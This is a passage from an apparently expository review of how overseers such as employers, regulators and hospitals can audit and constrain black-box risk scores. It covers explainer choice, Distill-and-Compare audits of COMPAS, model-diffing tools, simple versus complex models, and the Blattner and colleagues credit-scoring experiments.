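The most serious objection to a targeted explainer is that an overseer may only suspect where the disagreement lies. Theorem 2 can handle some of this uncertainty. If the variables are independent and the parties disagree only about weights, the value of seeing a variable is its variance times the expected square of the disagreement about its weight. Suppose the employer is sure of the 0.15 disagreement about gaps and thinks there is a one in four chance that the manager also gives degrees 0.3 too much weight. Seeing the gap is worth 0.0047 to her. Seeing the degree is worth ¼ × 0.3² × 0.25, or about 0.0056, so she should ask about degrees even though she and the manager probably agree about them.

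If the overseer has no idea where she disagrees with the model, she might assume that her disagreement about each variable is proportional to the weight the model gives it. The formula then gives the agnostic explainer. That explainer suits an overseer who expects to disagree most about the variables that affect the scores most, and in that sense it isn't neutral. This expectation is reasonable for someone who suspects general carelessness, but poor for someone worried about group differences, since the variables that separate groups may have only a small effect on the score.

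She can also search for the disagreement in data, which requires something to compare the model with.

### Comparing a risk score with outcomes

The obvious comparison for a risk score is what actually happened. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) compared a transparent copy of a risk score with a transparent model of the outcomes. They assume that the auditor can't run new cases through the model and has only past cases, with their scores, outcomes and at least some of the inputs. The news organisation ProPublica had data like this on COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. It got the data through a public records request to Broward County, which used the score.

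The auditor trains one model, the mimic, to predict the scores, and another, the outcome model, to predict the outcomes. Each model adds together a constant, a curve for each variable that shows how the prediction changes with it, and, if the auditor wants them, terms for pairs of variables. Because the parts are added, she can subtract the outcome model's curve for age from the mimic's and see at which ages the score is harsher than the outcomes justify. Tan and colleagues point out that there is no obvious way to compare two decision trees like this. They also put confidence intervals around each difference to avoid mistaking noise for a finding.

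The score may need rescaling before the comparison. For example, the Chicago Police Department's score for the risk of being involved in a shooting runs from 0 to 500. Below 350, the actual risk hardly changes with the score, and above that it rises steeply. Without a correction, this change in slope would look like a disagreement about every variable. Tan and colleagues therefore rescale such scores so that they are linearly related to the outcome on the scale the outcome model uses.

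They checked the method on two scores they already knew something about. The first was a published formula for the chance that a person stopped by the New York police has a weapon. It adds 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. From 126,457 stops with 40 variables, the mimic recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1, and zero for everything else. The second was a Chicago police score, which the police say uses eight of the 16 variables in the data. The mimic had access to all 16 but made almost no use of the other eight, which include race and sex, although the outcome model found useful information in them.

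The more closely a mimic follows the score, the more one can conclude from it. Tan and colleagues measure the fit by root mean squared error, which is in the same units as the score.

| Score | Range | Error of the mimic | Error as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon formula | 0–5 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Chicago Police | 0–500 | 17.2 | 3% |
| Lending Club | 2–36 | 2.60 | 8% |
| COMPAS | 1–10 | 2.01 | 22% |

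For Lending Club, an online lender, the comparison revealed a difference that an auditor might not have thought to look for. In the outcomes, a home mortgage raised the risk of default more for loans made in 2007 and 2008, around the subprime crisis, than for later ones. The score showed the same pattern much more weakly. Tan and colleagues suggest that the lender may update its score cautiously and with a delay.

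The COMPAS results are the most striking and the least certain. The score and the outcomes varied with the number of prior offences in nearly the same way. But the mimic model rated risk higher than the outcomes supported for African Americans and women, and lower for white defendants and men. It also rated 18- and 19-year-olds as low risk, although the outcome model put them among the highest. Tan and colleagues offer several explanations for differences like these. People over 70 make up only 0.5 percent of the data, and a developer may deliberately keep a score simple where cases are rare. A score that can't represent interactions may have to lower the risk of all young defendants to lower it for some of them. The outcomes may also reflect past discrimination, in which case a score could match them perfectly and still be unfair.

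The score may also use information that the auditor doesn't have. Tan and colleagues tested for this by checking whether the mimic and the outcome model made their largest errors on the same people, which should tend to happen if a missing variable affects the score and also helps to predict the outcome. The correlation between the two sets of errors was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three scores. Too little training data doesn't seem to be the main reason for the mimic's error, since adding 3,000 people reduced it only from 2.0 to 1.98, and training on just 1,000 people raised it only to 2.1. If the missing variables are related to race, they could produce some of the racial difference, so the difference is a reason to ask the developer for more data rather than proof of what the model does.

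Tan and colleagues see a key advantage in the auditor not needing to know in advance what to look for. The auditor doesn't need to know which variables matter, but the method does fix the standard of comparison, which is accuracy. In the hiring example, it would find nothing. The manager's preferred score is the average performance of applicants with the same résumé, so the mimic and the outcome model would agree about everything, including the gaps that the employer objects to. The method would work much better on a lender who inflates some customers' scores to earn fees, because those scores depart from actual repayment. An employer with a different aim could replace the outcome model with a model of her own target. The differences between the curves would then measure her disagreement with the manager, but she would have to know in advance what she wants.

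### Describing differences between two models

Other methods compare any two models, such as a new version and the one a regulator approved last year. *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (2023) introduces DeltaXplainer, which labels each case by whether the two models make the same prediction, then trains a decision tree to predict the labels. Each branch that ends in disagreement becomes a rule. Suppose the employer compares the manager's invitations with those her own scores would produce at a cut-off of 0.5. The two differ only for graduates with a gap, so the tree would return the rule "has a degree and has a gap". A regression on either variable alone would miss this interaction. The rule doesn't show which model invites more of these applicants, but she can find out by looking up a few of them.

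Neural networks often take pixels or words as inputs, and a rule about single inputs would mean little. *Representational Difference Explanations* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) compares how two image models represent the same pictures internally. On models with known conceptual differences, the method recovered distinctions that existing explanation techniques missed. For language models, *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) searches for narrow kinds of text that one model generates more easily than another. Examples include the "were" in "if you were" and exclamation marks after emotional statements. An average over a whole body of text would hide differences this small.

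A language model can also write the description. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a method in which two models answer the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. Another language model lists the differences between each pair of answers. The method then groups similar differences, summarises each group in one statement and records which model shows the behaviour more often. An alternative passes both sets of answers through a third model and picks out the internal features whose frequency differs most between the two sets.

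Both versions detect recurring differences, using prompts that don't target any particular behaviour. That may suit an overseer who has no specific worry. But if a model misbehaves on one prompt in 10,000, 1,000 untargeted prompts have only about a 10 percent chance of producing even one example, and a single example may not be enough to form a group. To find rare behaviour that matters to her, the overseer has to choose prompts likely to bring it out.

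## Requiring a simple model or accepting a summary of a complex one

So far the employer has let the manager use any model he likes and has set conditions on a summary of it. She could instead forbid every model she can't read in full. Similarly, a bank regulator might require a formula with five variables, and an insurer might require a short checklist for heart attack risk. Blattner and colleagues compare the two policies in their delegation game. The better policy for the overseer depends on whether a few variables can describe her disagreement with the developer better than they can describe the score she wants.

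### What each policy costs the overseer

For Blattner and colleagues, a simple model is a linear formula in a few variables $x_S$ and a constant. If the overseer permits only such models, the summary and the model are the same, and she can dictate every coefficient. This leaves the developer no room to follow his own preferences, but the model also can't capture anything useful beyond what those few variables express. Her best formula is the projection of her target $f_O$ onto the variables and the constant, and her loss is the part of $f_O$ that this projection misses.

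If she permits any model and demands the coefficients of its summary, her loss is the part of the disagreement that the summary variables miss. Let $S_1$ be the variables in the summary and $S_2$ the variables in the simple model. Theorem 1 states that under a model shift, the overseer does better with the summary if and only if

$$\min_{\beta}E\big[(f_D(x)-f_O(x)-x_{S_1}'\beta)^2\big]<\min_{\beta}E\big[(f_O(x)-x_{S_2}'\beta)^2\big].$$

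Corollary 2 makes the comparison fair by giving each policy its best $k$ variables:

$$\min_{|S|\le k}\min_{\beta}E\big[(f_D(x)-f_O(x)-x_S'\beta)^2\big]<\min_{|S|\le k}\min_{\beta}E\big[(f_O(x)-x_S'\beta)^2\big].$$

The left side is now the error of the targeted explainer.

When both policies use the same variables, the condition has a simpler form. The simple model costs her $E[r_O^2]$ and the summary costs her $E[(r_D-r_O)^2]$, where $r_O$ and $r_D$ are again the remainders of the two targets. Multiplying out the square shows that the summary wins when

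$$E[r_D\,r_O]>\tfrac12\,E[r_D^2].$$

Roughly, the overseer should let the developer use the other variables if she wants them to have more than half the effect he will give them. For example, if he penalises résumé gaps exactly twice as heavily as she would like, his penalty is as far from her target as no penalty at all.

### Three employers and one manager

Suppose the employer can take in only one variable besides the constant. Her best simple model uses the degree, so all graduates score 0.60 and everyone else scores 0.40. She also wanted the interaction term and a weight of −0.05 on gaps, but this model omits both. Her loss is 0.05² × 0.21 + 0.1² × 0.0525 = 0.00105, where 0.0525 is the variance of the interaction term. The table compares the simple model's loss with the loss under the two summaries, for her and for two employers with other views about gaps.

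| Rule | Wants −0.05 on gaps | Wants −0.18 on gaps | Wants gaps ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any model, summary on the degree (agnostic) | 0.00473 | 0.00008 | 0.00893 |
| Any model, summary on the gap (targeted) | 0 | 0 | 0.00053 |
| Simple model on the degree | 0.00105 | 0.00733 | 0 |

For the first employer, the simple model is better than the agnostic summary but worse than the targeted one. An overseer who can't find out where the disagreement is may therefore be right to require a simple model, even though the targeted summary would be better.

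The second employer almost agrees with the manager. She loses far more by banning a useful variable than by tolerating his slightly harsher use of it, so she does better with even the wrong summary than with the simple model. With a summary on the degree, the two policies are equally good for an employer who wants a weight of about −0.094. This break-even weight is a little less than half of the manager's −0.2 because allowing his model also keeps the interaction term, which she wants.

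The third employer thinks that a gap should not affect anyone's score, whether or not they have a degree. The simple model achieves this. A summary on the gap can bring the average effect of a gap to zero, but the manager would still treat gaps differently for graduates and non-graduates. The overseer's target is simple, but her disagreement with the manager is complex because it depends on whether the applicant has a degree. The case for a simple model is therefore strong when the law or the overseer's principles rule out most of the data as grounds for a decision.

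The manager prefers the summary in all three columns. Under the first employer, he loses 0.0047 with the targeted summary and 0.0089 with the simple model. Whenever the two policies use the same variables, they impose the same coefficients on him, but the simple model also removes his remainder. So if the overseer prefers the summary too, a ban on complex models makes both worse off.

The lender and the regulator can also want a variable to affect the score in opposite directions. In the earlier credit example, the lender wanted a home-equity credit line to add 0.06 to an applicant's score, and the regulator wanted it to subtract 0.10. Suppose that half of the applicants have such a line, that half have a past default, that the two are independent, and that the regulator sees a summary covering only past default. If she permits any model, the weight on the credit line is 0.16 away from her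 target, a loss of 0.0064. If she permits only a formula based on past default, the weight is 0.10 away, a loss of 0.0025. Blattner and colleagues point out that permitting any model is then worthwhile only if the interaction between the two variables is valuable enough. With these numbers, the effect of a credit line would have to differ by about 0.25 between applicants with and without a past default. A summary covering the credit line would avoid the problem.

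For an overseer who dislikes a difference between group averages, Theorem 1 becomes

$$\left(\frac{\lambda}{2\bar g(1-\bar g)}\right)^{2}\min_{\beta}E\big[(g(x)-x_{S_1}'\beta)^2\big]<\min_{\beta}E\big[(f_O(x)-x_{S_2}'\beta)^2\big].$$

(The 2023 version of the paper omits the square on the first factor, but it follows from the definition of her target.) Doubling her penalty $\lambda$ quadruples the left side, so a strong dislike of group differences can make a simple model the better choice for her. This can't happen if the summary variables fully account for group membership, as the gap does in the hiring example, because the left side is then zero for any penalty.

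### Simplicity without control of the weights

The simple model does well in these comparisons partly because the overseer also chooses its coefficients. Many demands for simple models leave that choice to the developer. Suppose the employer permits any formula that adds a weight for the degree to a weight for the gap, and lets the manager set both. He keeps his −0.2 on gaps and drops the interaction term. She then loses 0.0047 from their disagreement and 0.0005 from dropping an interaction they both wanted. The total is about 0.0053, which is more than she would lose with no rule. If she sets the weights herself, her loss falls to 0.0005.

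Being able to read a model therefore helps her only if she knows what to ask for and has the power to insist on it. She needs to know her own target under either policy. To choose a targeted summary, she also needs some idea of the developer's target.

### How a simple model can create disagreement

Under a covariate shift, a vendor who can use any function already gives the hospital the scores it wants, so by Theorem 1 a limit on complexity can only do harm. A rule that forces the vendor to use a simpler function can create a disagreement.

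Suppose a patient's risk of a disease is 0.40 with a diagnosed heart condition and 0.10 without one, whatever the patient's blood pressure. If the vendor can use the diagnosis, his most accurate score for each patient is the same as the hospital's. The hospital then forbids him to use it, so he has only blood pressure. Among patients with high blood pressure, 20 percent in the vendor's sample have the heart condition, compared with 60 percent at the hospital. The most accurate score for a patient with high blood pressure is therefore 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.16 in the vendor's sample and 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.28 at the hospital.

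The hospital can order the vendor to use a score of 0.28, since it controls a simple model completely. But that score is 0.18 too high for patients without the heart condition and 0.12 too low for those with it. If the hospital must exclude a variable, Blattner and colleagues advise it to keep the one that matters most among its own patients.

The argument for letting the vendor choose how complex the model is still assumes ample data. With hundreds of variables, most combinations of values occur once or never, so even a flexible model has to pool patients who differ in some respects. A developer who is short of data therefore has to pool different patients much as one required to build a simple model does, and a hospital with unusual patients should still test the tool on them.

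### The case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that explaining black box models after the fact is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could cause catastrophic harm, and that developers should instead build models that are interpretable from the start. She describes applications in criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision where interpretable models might replace black boxes.

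*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) says it is unclear whether any high-stakes decision requires a black box for accuracy. Machine learning developed mainly for low-stakes tasks, such as recognising handwriting and placing online advertisements, where a single error does little harm. According to the paper, most people who use machine learning don't try to build an interpretable model, so the lack of one in a given field is weak evidence that none would work. One of its examples is Google's decision during the 2018 California wildfires to replace the Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model.

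If an interpretable model matches the best complex one, the right side of the inequality is close to zero, and the theorem gives no reason to permit the complex model. The overseer could have nearly everything she wants in a form she can read. The dispute is therefore largely about how much accuracy a simple model loses in a particular application. There is reason to expect a small loss where chance plays a large part in the outcome, as in loan repayment, because many models then predict about equally well and some of them may be simple. In the credit data, a linear formula with all 518 variables performs nearly as well as the boosted trees, but one with five variables does not.

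The two sides also mean different things by a simple model. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* calls a model interpretable if it provides its reasoning for each prediction. The theorem requires a formula short enough for the overseer to understand as a whole. The linear formula with 518 variables might meet the first standard, since anyone can list what each variable adds to an applicant's score, but it is too long to meet the second. A tree with three questions meets both standards, but the theorem doesn't cover it because it isn't a linear formula in the original variables. If the overseer could also choose from short trees, the simple policy would do at least as well as in the theorem.

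Simple models also have advantages that the theorem leaves out. A formula is the same in every population, but the projection of a complex model can change when the applicants do. A formula also determines every score, so a manager who cares only about whom he invites can't satisfy it on average while still inviting the same people. An overseer can check it by working out a few scores by hand. It can also help applicants understand decisions about them. The Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight* points out that someone whose credit card application was rejected by an algorithm will probably not accept "I don't know why that happened" as an answer. Five coefficients that describe the average applicant won't explain the decision either.

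Blattner and colleagues reply that requiring full interpretability can force a developer to give up useful flexibility and leave everyone worse off. Their use of summaries also avoids part of Rudin's criticism. An explanation of a black box is dangerous when someone who reads it believes she now understands the model. The employer who demands a weight of −0.05 on gaps doesn't need to believe that, because she is using the summary to restrict the manager, and it can do so even though it leaves out most of his model.

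An overseer could start by finding out how accurate the best simple model is. If it is nearly as accurate as the complex one, the advantages above favour it. She should be wary of leaving this test to a developer who would rather keep the complex model, because he has little reason to work hard on the alternative. An independent team with access to the same data would provide a better comparison. She could also combine the two policies by limiting the model's complexity somewhat and setting conditions on its summary. Blattner and colleagues accept that this could do better than either policy alone but doubt that it is realistic.

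### Putting the overseer's objective into training

Another option is to change the objective the developer trains the model on. If the manager minimised the employer's loss instead of his own, his best model would be her target, $f_O$, and she wouldn't need a summary. But she can't tell from the finished model which objective produced it, so she would have to inspect the training process. Blattner and colleagues study only the finished function, but they suggest that looking at the whole process may be necessary for legal reasons and could make models more transparent without limiting their complexity. Gillis and colleagues note that a regulator can set a rule for one stage and check compliance at a later one. The regulator could prescribe the training procedure in advance and investigate only if something goes wrong, which requires fewer audits but lets some harm happen first.

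Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, found a problem that arises even when the developer cooperates fully. They studied a model that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, where missing a case is much worse than raising a false alarm. Suppose a missed case is 99 times as costly. Developers commonly put this preference into training by multiplying the loss on pneumonia cases by 99. Autor and colleagues compared this with training the model without weights and adjusting its predictions afterwards. If the unweighted model gives a probability $q$ of pneumonia, the adjusted prediction in the case of two classes is

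$$p=\frac{99q}{99q+(1-q)}.$$

An X-ray with a 1 percent chance of pneumonia gets an adjusted prediction of 0.50, and one with a 5 percent chance gets 0.84. The adjustment applies the same preference for caution, but only after the model has learned to read X-rays.

They compared the two methods using neural networks on four chest conditions and two sets of everyday images, with a weight of 99 on one class in each task. They judged both methods by the weighted loss, which only the first method had used in training. The table gives averages over five runs.

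| Class with the high weight | Loss after weighted training | Loss after later adjustment | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4% |
| Infiltration (a shadow on the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1% |
| Cats | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27% |
| Maple trees | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15% |

Later adjustment scored better every time, even though the model trained with weights had been trained on the measure used for the comparison. The gains were smaller when Autor and colleagues scored the final classifications instead of the probabilities. For pneumonia, the score rose from 0.292 to 0.309, but for an enlarged heart and for infiltration it stayed the same to three decimal places.

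Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating two tasks that training combines: learning how likely pneumonia is, and choosing what to output given that likelihood. The weights give the right incentive for choosing but can weaken the incentive for learning. Suppose the network could learn to separate X-rays with a 20 percent chance of pneumonia from those with a 50 percent chance. With the weights, the best outputs for the two groups are 0.96 and 0.99, which are nearly the same. Training changes a network in whatever direction reduces the loss, and telling these groups apart would reduce it very little. The distinction matters much more near 1 percent, where a rise from 0.5 to 2 percent moves the best output from 0.33 to 0.67. They therefore allow that weighted training might work better on tasks where the early learning is very easy.

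These results don't justify ignoring the overseer's objective, because weighted training clearly beat unweighted training when nobody adjusted the predictions afterwards. The experiments cover only image classification, and Autor and colleagues set aside fairness and changes in the population. They do see a resemblance to earlier research on fairness, which found it better to train a predictor without constraints and then adjust the decisions.

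The employer's objective allows the same order of work. Her target is the manager's score minus a multiple of $g(x)-\bar g$, so he can train one model to predict performance and another to predict the share of men, then combine them. Blattner and colleagues also correct the lender's model after training. Keeping the steps separate also makes oversight easier, because an overseer can check the prediction and the preference independently. To check the prediction, the overseer can test whether about one in 20 of the X-rays to which the unadjusted model gives a 5 percent chance of pneumonia do show it. The preference is the weight of 99, a judgement about how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm, and a hospital can debate it without knowing anything about neural networks.

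## Evidence from credit scoring

Whether a summary serves a regulator better than a simple model depends on how much accuracy the simple model loses and what share of the disagreement a few variables can capture. These quantities can't be derived from theory, but Blattner and colleagues estimate both from American credit files. The 2023 and 2024 versions of their paper report the same results.

### The data

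Blattner and colleagues use a random sample of about 300,000 people who opened a credit card in 2012. From the 518 variables in the credit files, they predict whether each person defaults, to any degree, within 24 months. They train every model on 80 percent of the sample and report results for the other 20 percent, about 60,000 people. Boosted trees predict best, with a mean squared error of 0.0934, but the alternatives come close. The error is 0.0946 for a random forest (which averages many separate trees), 0.0959 for a linear formula with all 518 variables, and 0.0973 for a neural network.

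Everyone in this sample already had a card, so the experiment shows how each rule would re-rank people some lender had accepted. A lender's actual applicants would include many riskier people.

Blattner and colleagues estimate who belongs to a racial or ethnic minority from names and addresses, a standard method in the industry. A model fitted to Florida voter registrations first estimates the probability that a person belongs to each group from the letters in their name. The researchers then update those probabilities using the racial makeup of the person's census block in 2000, and then of their block in 2010, and assign the person to the most probable group. Minorities together make up 19.7 percent of the sample. The method is systematically more likely to misclassify members of minorities who live in mostly non-minority areas, and these people tend to have more education and higher incomes.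 Blattner and colleagues doubt that this changes their conclusions qualitatively, but the gaps they measure partly reflect differences between neighbourhoods.

Blattner and colleagues assign the lender and the regulator a loss function each, compute the model each would prefer, and correct the lender's model with the projection formula. The results show what a summary rule could achieve on realistic data if the lender responded as the theory predicts. They don't test that prediction, because no lender or regulator took part.

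### A regulator who dislikes group differences

The first regulator dislikes a difference in average scores between minority and other cardholders. Blattner and colleagues set her penalty, $\lambda$, so that the scores of her ideal model are uncorrelated with minority status. Every summary and simple formula uses five variables and a constant. The gaps in the table are in percentage points, and a positive gap favours non-minority cardholders.

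| Model | Approval gap | Score gap | Squared error (lender's loss) | Regulator's loss (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's trees, no rule | 4.55 | 10.13 | 0.0934 | 0.1248 |
| Lender's trees, agnostic summary | 0.87 | 4.56 | 0.1025 | 0.1166 |
| Lender's trees, targeted summary | 0.04 | 3.98 | 0.1031 | 0.1154 |
| Lender's simple formula | 1.79 | 6.20 | 0.1103 | 0.1295 |
| Regulator's simple formula | 1.00 | 3.48 | 0.1142 | 0.1250 |
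| Regulator's ideal trees | −2.33 | 0.92 | 0.1077 | 0.1106 |

The lender's ten-point score gap reflects a real difference in repayment. Blattner and colleagues report a repayment rate of 84.1 percent for minority cardholders, almost the same as the overall 84.9 percent, but the standard deviation beside it fits a rate of about 75 percent, and the score gap implies about 77 percent. The lender is therefore not misjudging minority borrowers on average, and the regulator is asking it to accept less accurate scores to narrow the gap.

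The last column requires a value for $\lambda$, which the other columns imply. It follows from the formula for the regulator's target that the extra squared error of her ideal model, divided by the reduction in the score gap, equals $\lambda/2$. So

$$\lambda\approx\frac{2\,(0.1077-0.0934)}{0.1013-0.0092}\approx 0.31.$$

Her loss is then the squared error plus 0.31 times the score gap. This is a strong preference for a smaller gap, since she would accept 0.0031 more squared error to narrow it by one percentage point. That increase in error is larger than the entire advantage of the trees over the linear formula with 518 variables.

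Most of the regulator's gain comes from having a summary rule at all. By this arithmetic, the agnostic summary lowers her loss by 0.0082 and the targeted summary by 0.0094, so choosing the right variables accounts for about an eighth of the improvement. In the hiring example, the agnostic summary was useless because the degree was unrelated to gender. In real credit files, the variables that predict default also help predict minority status, so even a rule with poorly chosen variables covers much of the disagreement. The agnostic summary closes about 60 percent of the score gap that the regulator's ideal model would close, and the targeted summary about 67 percent.

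Both summaries are better for both sides than either simple formula. The lender does slightly better with the agnostic summary than with the targeted one (his loss in squared error is 0.0091 instead of 0.0097), although Blattner and colleagues write that the targeted explainer gives the best outcomes for regulator and lender alike. He would prefer no rule to either summary. The regulator is no better off with her own simple formula than with no rule, since the two losses differ by only 0.0002. Banning complex models would therefore gain her nothing, and it would make the lender's predictions much less accurate.

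The theory also suggests a rule that Blattner and colleagues didn't try on these data. If the regulator limited the score gap itself to 0.92 points, a lender who minimises squared error would choose the regulator's ideal model, and the regulator's loss would fall to 0.1106. The objections to relying on a single average still apply, and the regulator would have to know or estimate which group each person in the audit sample belongs to, but she also needs group data to choose the five targeted variables.

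### Scores and approvals

The most quoted result is the fall in the approval gap from 4.55 points to 0.04, but this regulator's penalty does not measure approvals. Under the targeted summary, average scores still differ by almost four points, and her ideal model would give minority cardholders an approval rate 2.33 points higher than that of others. The near-zero approval gap is partly luck. A regulator who wanted equal approval rates would have a different target and might choose other variables.

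Blattner and colleagues use squared error because scores can also affect the terms of a loan, and because different lenders may use different cutoffs. They describe the lender as approving everyone with at least an 85 percent chance of repayment. But their figures for the second regulator, who worries about a downturn, suggest that the lender approves the top-scoring 85 percent of applicants instead. The approval rates for people who default and people who repay combine to 85 percent of applicants under every model, even though the average score varies widely. If so, only the ranking of applicants affects approvals, and a rule that raises or lowers all scores equally does not change who gets a card.

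Blattner and colleagues say in their introduction that the simple model reduces the approval gap by only 1.0 percentage point, but their results show that the regulator's formula reduces it by 3.55 points, to 1.00. On approvals alone, the simple formula does about as well as the agnostic summary, and its weakness is accuracy.

The published tables include no margins of error. With about 11,800 minority cardholders in the test data and 85 percent of people approved, chance could move a single approval gap by about 0.7 points either way. The difference between the agnostic summary's 0.87 and the simple formula's 1.00 may therefore be due to chance. The drop from 0.87 to 0.04 is more credible, since both rules score the same people and share much of their random error, but its exact size is uncertain.

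### The variables each explainer chose

The agnostic explainer picks five variables that predict default. Two directly measure past late payments: the percentage of a person's accounts that were ever delinquent and the number that were ever sixty or more days late. Two are flags that are on when the file shows no third-party debt collections, one for collections of any kind and one for non-medical collections. The fifth is a flag that is on when the file has no recent balance for a premium bank card.

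The targeted explainer keeps the premium card flag and the flag for non-medical collections. It replaces the other three with the average credit limit on the person's cards, a measure of whether they pay off their balances in full, and a second premium card flag that nearly duplicates the first.

Blattner and colleagues describe the first set as a history of credit risk and the second as broader patterns in credit use and access. They suggest that the second set may be closer to the causes of inequality, such as past exclusion from formal credit markets. The correlations support this to some extent.

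| Variable | Chosen by | Correlation with default | Correlation with minority status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage of accounts ever delinquent | Agnostic | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| No third-party collection on file | Agnostic | −0.31 | −0.18 |
| Accounts ever sixty or more days late | Agnostic | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| No non-medical collection on file | Both | −0.31 | −0.18 |
| No recent premium card balance on file | Both | 0.26 | 0.21 |
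| Average card credit limit | Targeted | −0.20 | −0.18 |
| Pays balances in full | Targeted | −0.21 | −0.17 |

The clearest contrast is that the number of accounts sixty days late predicts default much better than the average credit limit does, but predicts minority status less well. The other new variable is no more closely related to minority status than two of the variables it replaces. Its advantage, if any, is that it adds information the remaining variables lack, since the two delinquency measures overlap with each other, as do the two collection flags.

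In the lender's model, predicted default falls by about 4 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in average credit limit. The regulator would instead require it to rise by 0.8 points. Paying balances in full would lower predicted default by 1 point instead of 5, and having no non-medical collections would lower it by 5 points instead of about 10. The lender would therefore have to give less weight to signs of good standing that minority cardholders are less likely to show.

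The agnostic coefficients are harder to interpret. The regulator lowers the weight on the percentage of delinquent accounts from 0.26 to 0.14 and moves the weight on accounts sixty days late from −0.27 to −0.13. If every variable has a standard deviation of 1, as Blattner and colleagues say, the −0.27 is compatible with the positive correlation of 0.33 only if the five variables are almost perfectly correlated with one another. Ordinary overlap between the two delinquency measures can't explain the −0.27, so the printed weights may contain an error or be in different units.

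### A regulator who worries about a downturn

The second regulator cares only about how well the score predicts default in a bad state of the economy. Blattner and colleagues have no data from such a state, so they construct one by adding 50,000 people whom lenders had recently turned down for a credit card. They assume that these people all default in the bad state and repay in the good state, while each of the other 300,000 people behaves the same way in both states. The lender gives the bad state a weight of 20 percent, and the regulator gives it 100 percent.

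The lender and the regulator then disagree about a person's score in proportion to the chance that they belong to the rejected group, so the targeted explainer searches for variables that predict rejection. The good state is hardly realistic for the rejected group. On average, 24 percent of their accounts had been delinquent at some point and they had 2.4 unpaid collections, compared with 12 percent and 0.7 for people who got a card. An actual recession would also push some existing cardholders into default. The experiment illustrates the theory with real credit files, but it can't be used to estimate what a summary rule would do in a recession.

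| Model | Error, good state | Error, bad state (regulator's loss) | Lender's loss at 80/20 (calculated) | Defaulters approved, bad state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's trees, no rule | 0.0932 | 0.1778 | 0.1101 | 64.8% |
| Lender's trees, agnostic summary | 0.1231 | 0.1564 | 0.1298 | 64.0% |
| Lender's trees, targeted summary | 0.1246 | 0.1555 | 0.1308 | 63.5% |
| Lender's simple formula | 0.1044 | 0.1959 | 0.1227 | 67.8% |
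| Regulator's simple formula | 0.1333 | 0.1752 | 0.1417 | 67.7% |
| Regulator's ideal trees | 0.1305 | 0.1513 | 0.1347 | 62.1% |

Targeting adds very little here. It lowers the bad-state error from 0.1564 to 0.1555, about 4 percent of the total improvement over no rule. Blattner and colleagues say this is because the two sets of variables are similar. The targeted explainer selects the percentage of delinquent accounts, the number of unpaid collections and three flags for missing entries about bank cards. Together these describe a history of credit risk, much as the agnostic set does.

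The constant in the regression is probably a bigger reason. The rejected group makes up about one seventh of the combined sample, and the regulator wants their predicted default to be 80 percentage points higher than the lender does. Her average prediction is therefore higher than his by 0.8/7, or 0.114. If she required only the right average and no coefficients, the bad-state error would fall by the square of that difference, 0.013. The full targeted rule lowers it by 0.022, so more than half of the gain comes from the constant. Both summaries include the constant, so the choice of five variables can affect only the rest of the gain.

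This also explains why approvals change so little. If the lender always approves the top 85 percent, a higher average prediction doesn't remove anyone from the list. The targeted rule reduces the share of bad-state defaulters who get a card by only 1.3 percentage points. The regulator's own simple formula gets the average right for a downturn, and its squared error is slightly lower than that of unregulated trees. But it ranks people poorly, so 67.7 percent of these defaulters get a card under the formula, compared with 64.8 percent under the trees.

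### Whether the lender also gains in the downturn case

Blattner and colleagues conclude that both sides prefer the trees with a summary to a simple model. In the downturn case, this is true if the alternative is the regulator's simple formula, which gives the lender a loss of 0.1417, but not if the lender can choose the formula's coefficients. The lender's loss would then be 0.1227, lower than with either summary. The regulator would be much worse off with that formula, so the two would disagree about which policy to adopt.

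A milder rule, asking for coefficients halfway between the lender's and the regulator's, could satisfy both. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its preferred coefficients, so the lender's loss would rise by only a quarter as much as under the full rule, and the regulator would give up only a quarter of the gain. With the targeted summary, the lender's loss would be about 0.115 and the regulator's about 0.161, both lower than under either simple formula. Blattner and colleagues plot such compromises as a curve. Their claim that the trees with a summary beat every simple model makes sense for the curve as a whole, but it doesn't hold for the full-strength rule in their table.

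### Where the simple formula loses accuracy

The simple formula is linear and uses five variables, while the trees use 518. In the first experiment, the lender's error rises from 0.0934 with the trees to 0.1103 with the simple formula. A linear formula with all 518 variables has an error of 0.0959, so switching from trees to a linear formula accounts for about 15 percent of the increase. The other 85 percent comes from the limit of five variables.

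The experiment is therefore better evidence for letting a lender use many variables than for allowing a model with a complicated form. The summary rule would also work for the long linear formula. The targeted summary requires a correction that adds about 0.0097 to the squared error of either model. The corrected linear formula would have an error of about 0.106, still well below that of either short formula.

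The five-variable formula is also a weak baseline. Blattner and colleagues select its variables with LASSO, which for the lender's model picks two overlapping measures of delinquency and two overlapping flags for collections. Someone who shares Rudin's view of interpretable models would search for the best short formula, or try a short tree or a points system, and might well lose less accuracy. Blattner and colleagues repeat the comparison with ten and twenty variables and report that the pattern holds, but those formulas are also linear regressions on variables chosen by LASSO.

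A benchmark model that predicts default from a commercially available credit score alone has an error of 0.1031, the same as that of the trees under the targeted summary. A lender who builds a model from 518 variables and then satisfies this regulator therefore predicts no better than one who buys a standard score and faces no rule. Both predict considerably better than either five-variable formula.

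### Tests of commercial explanation tools

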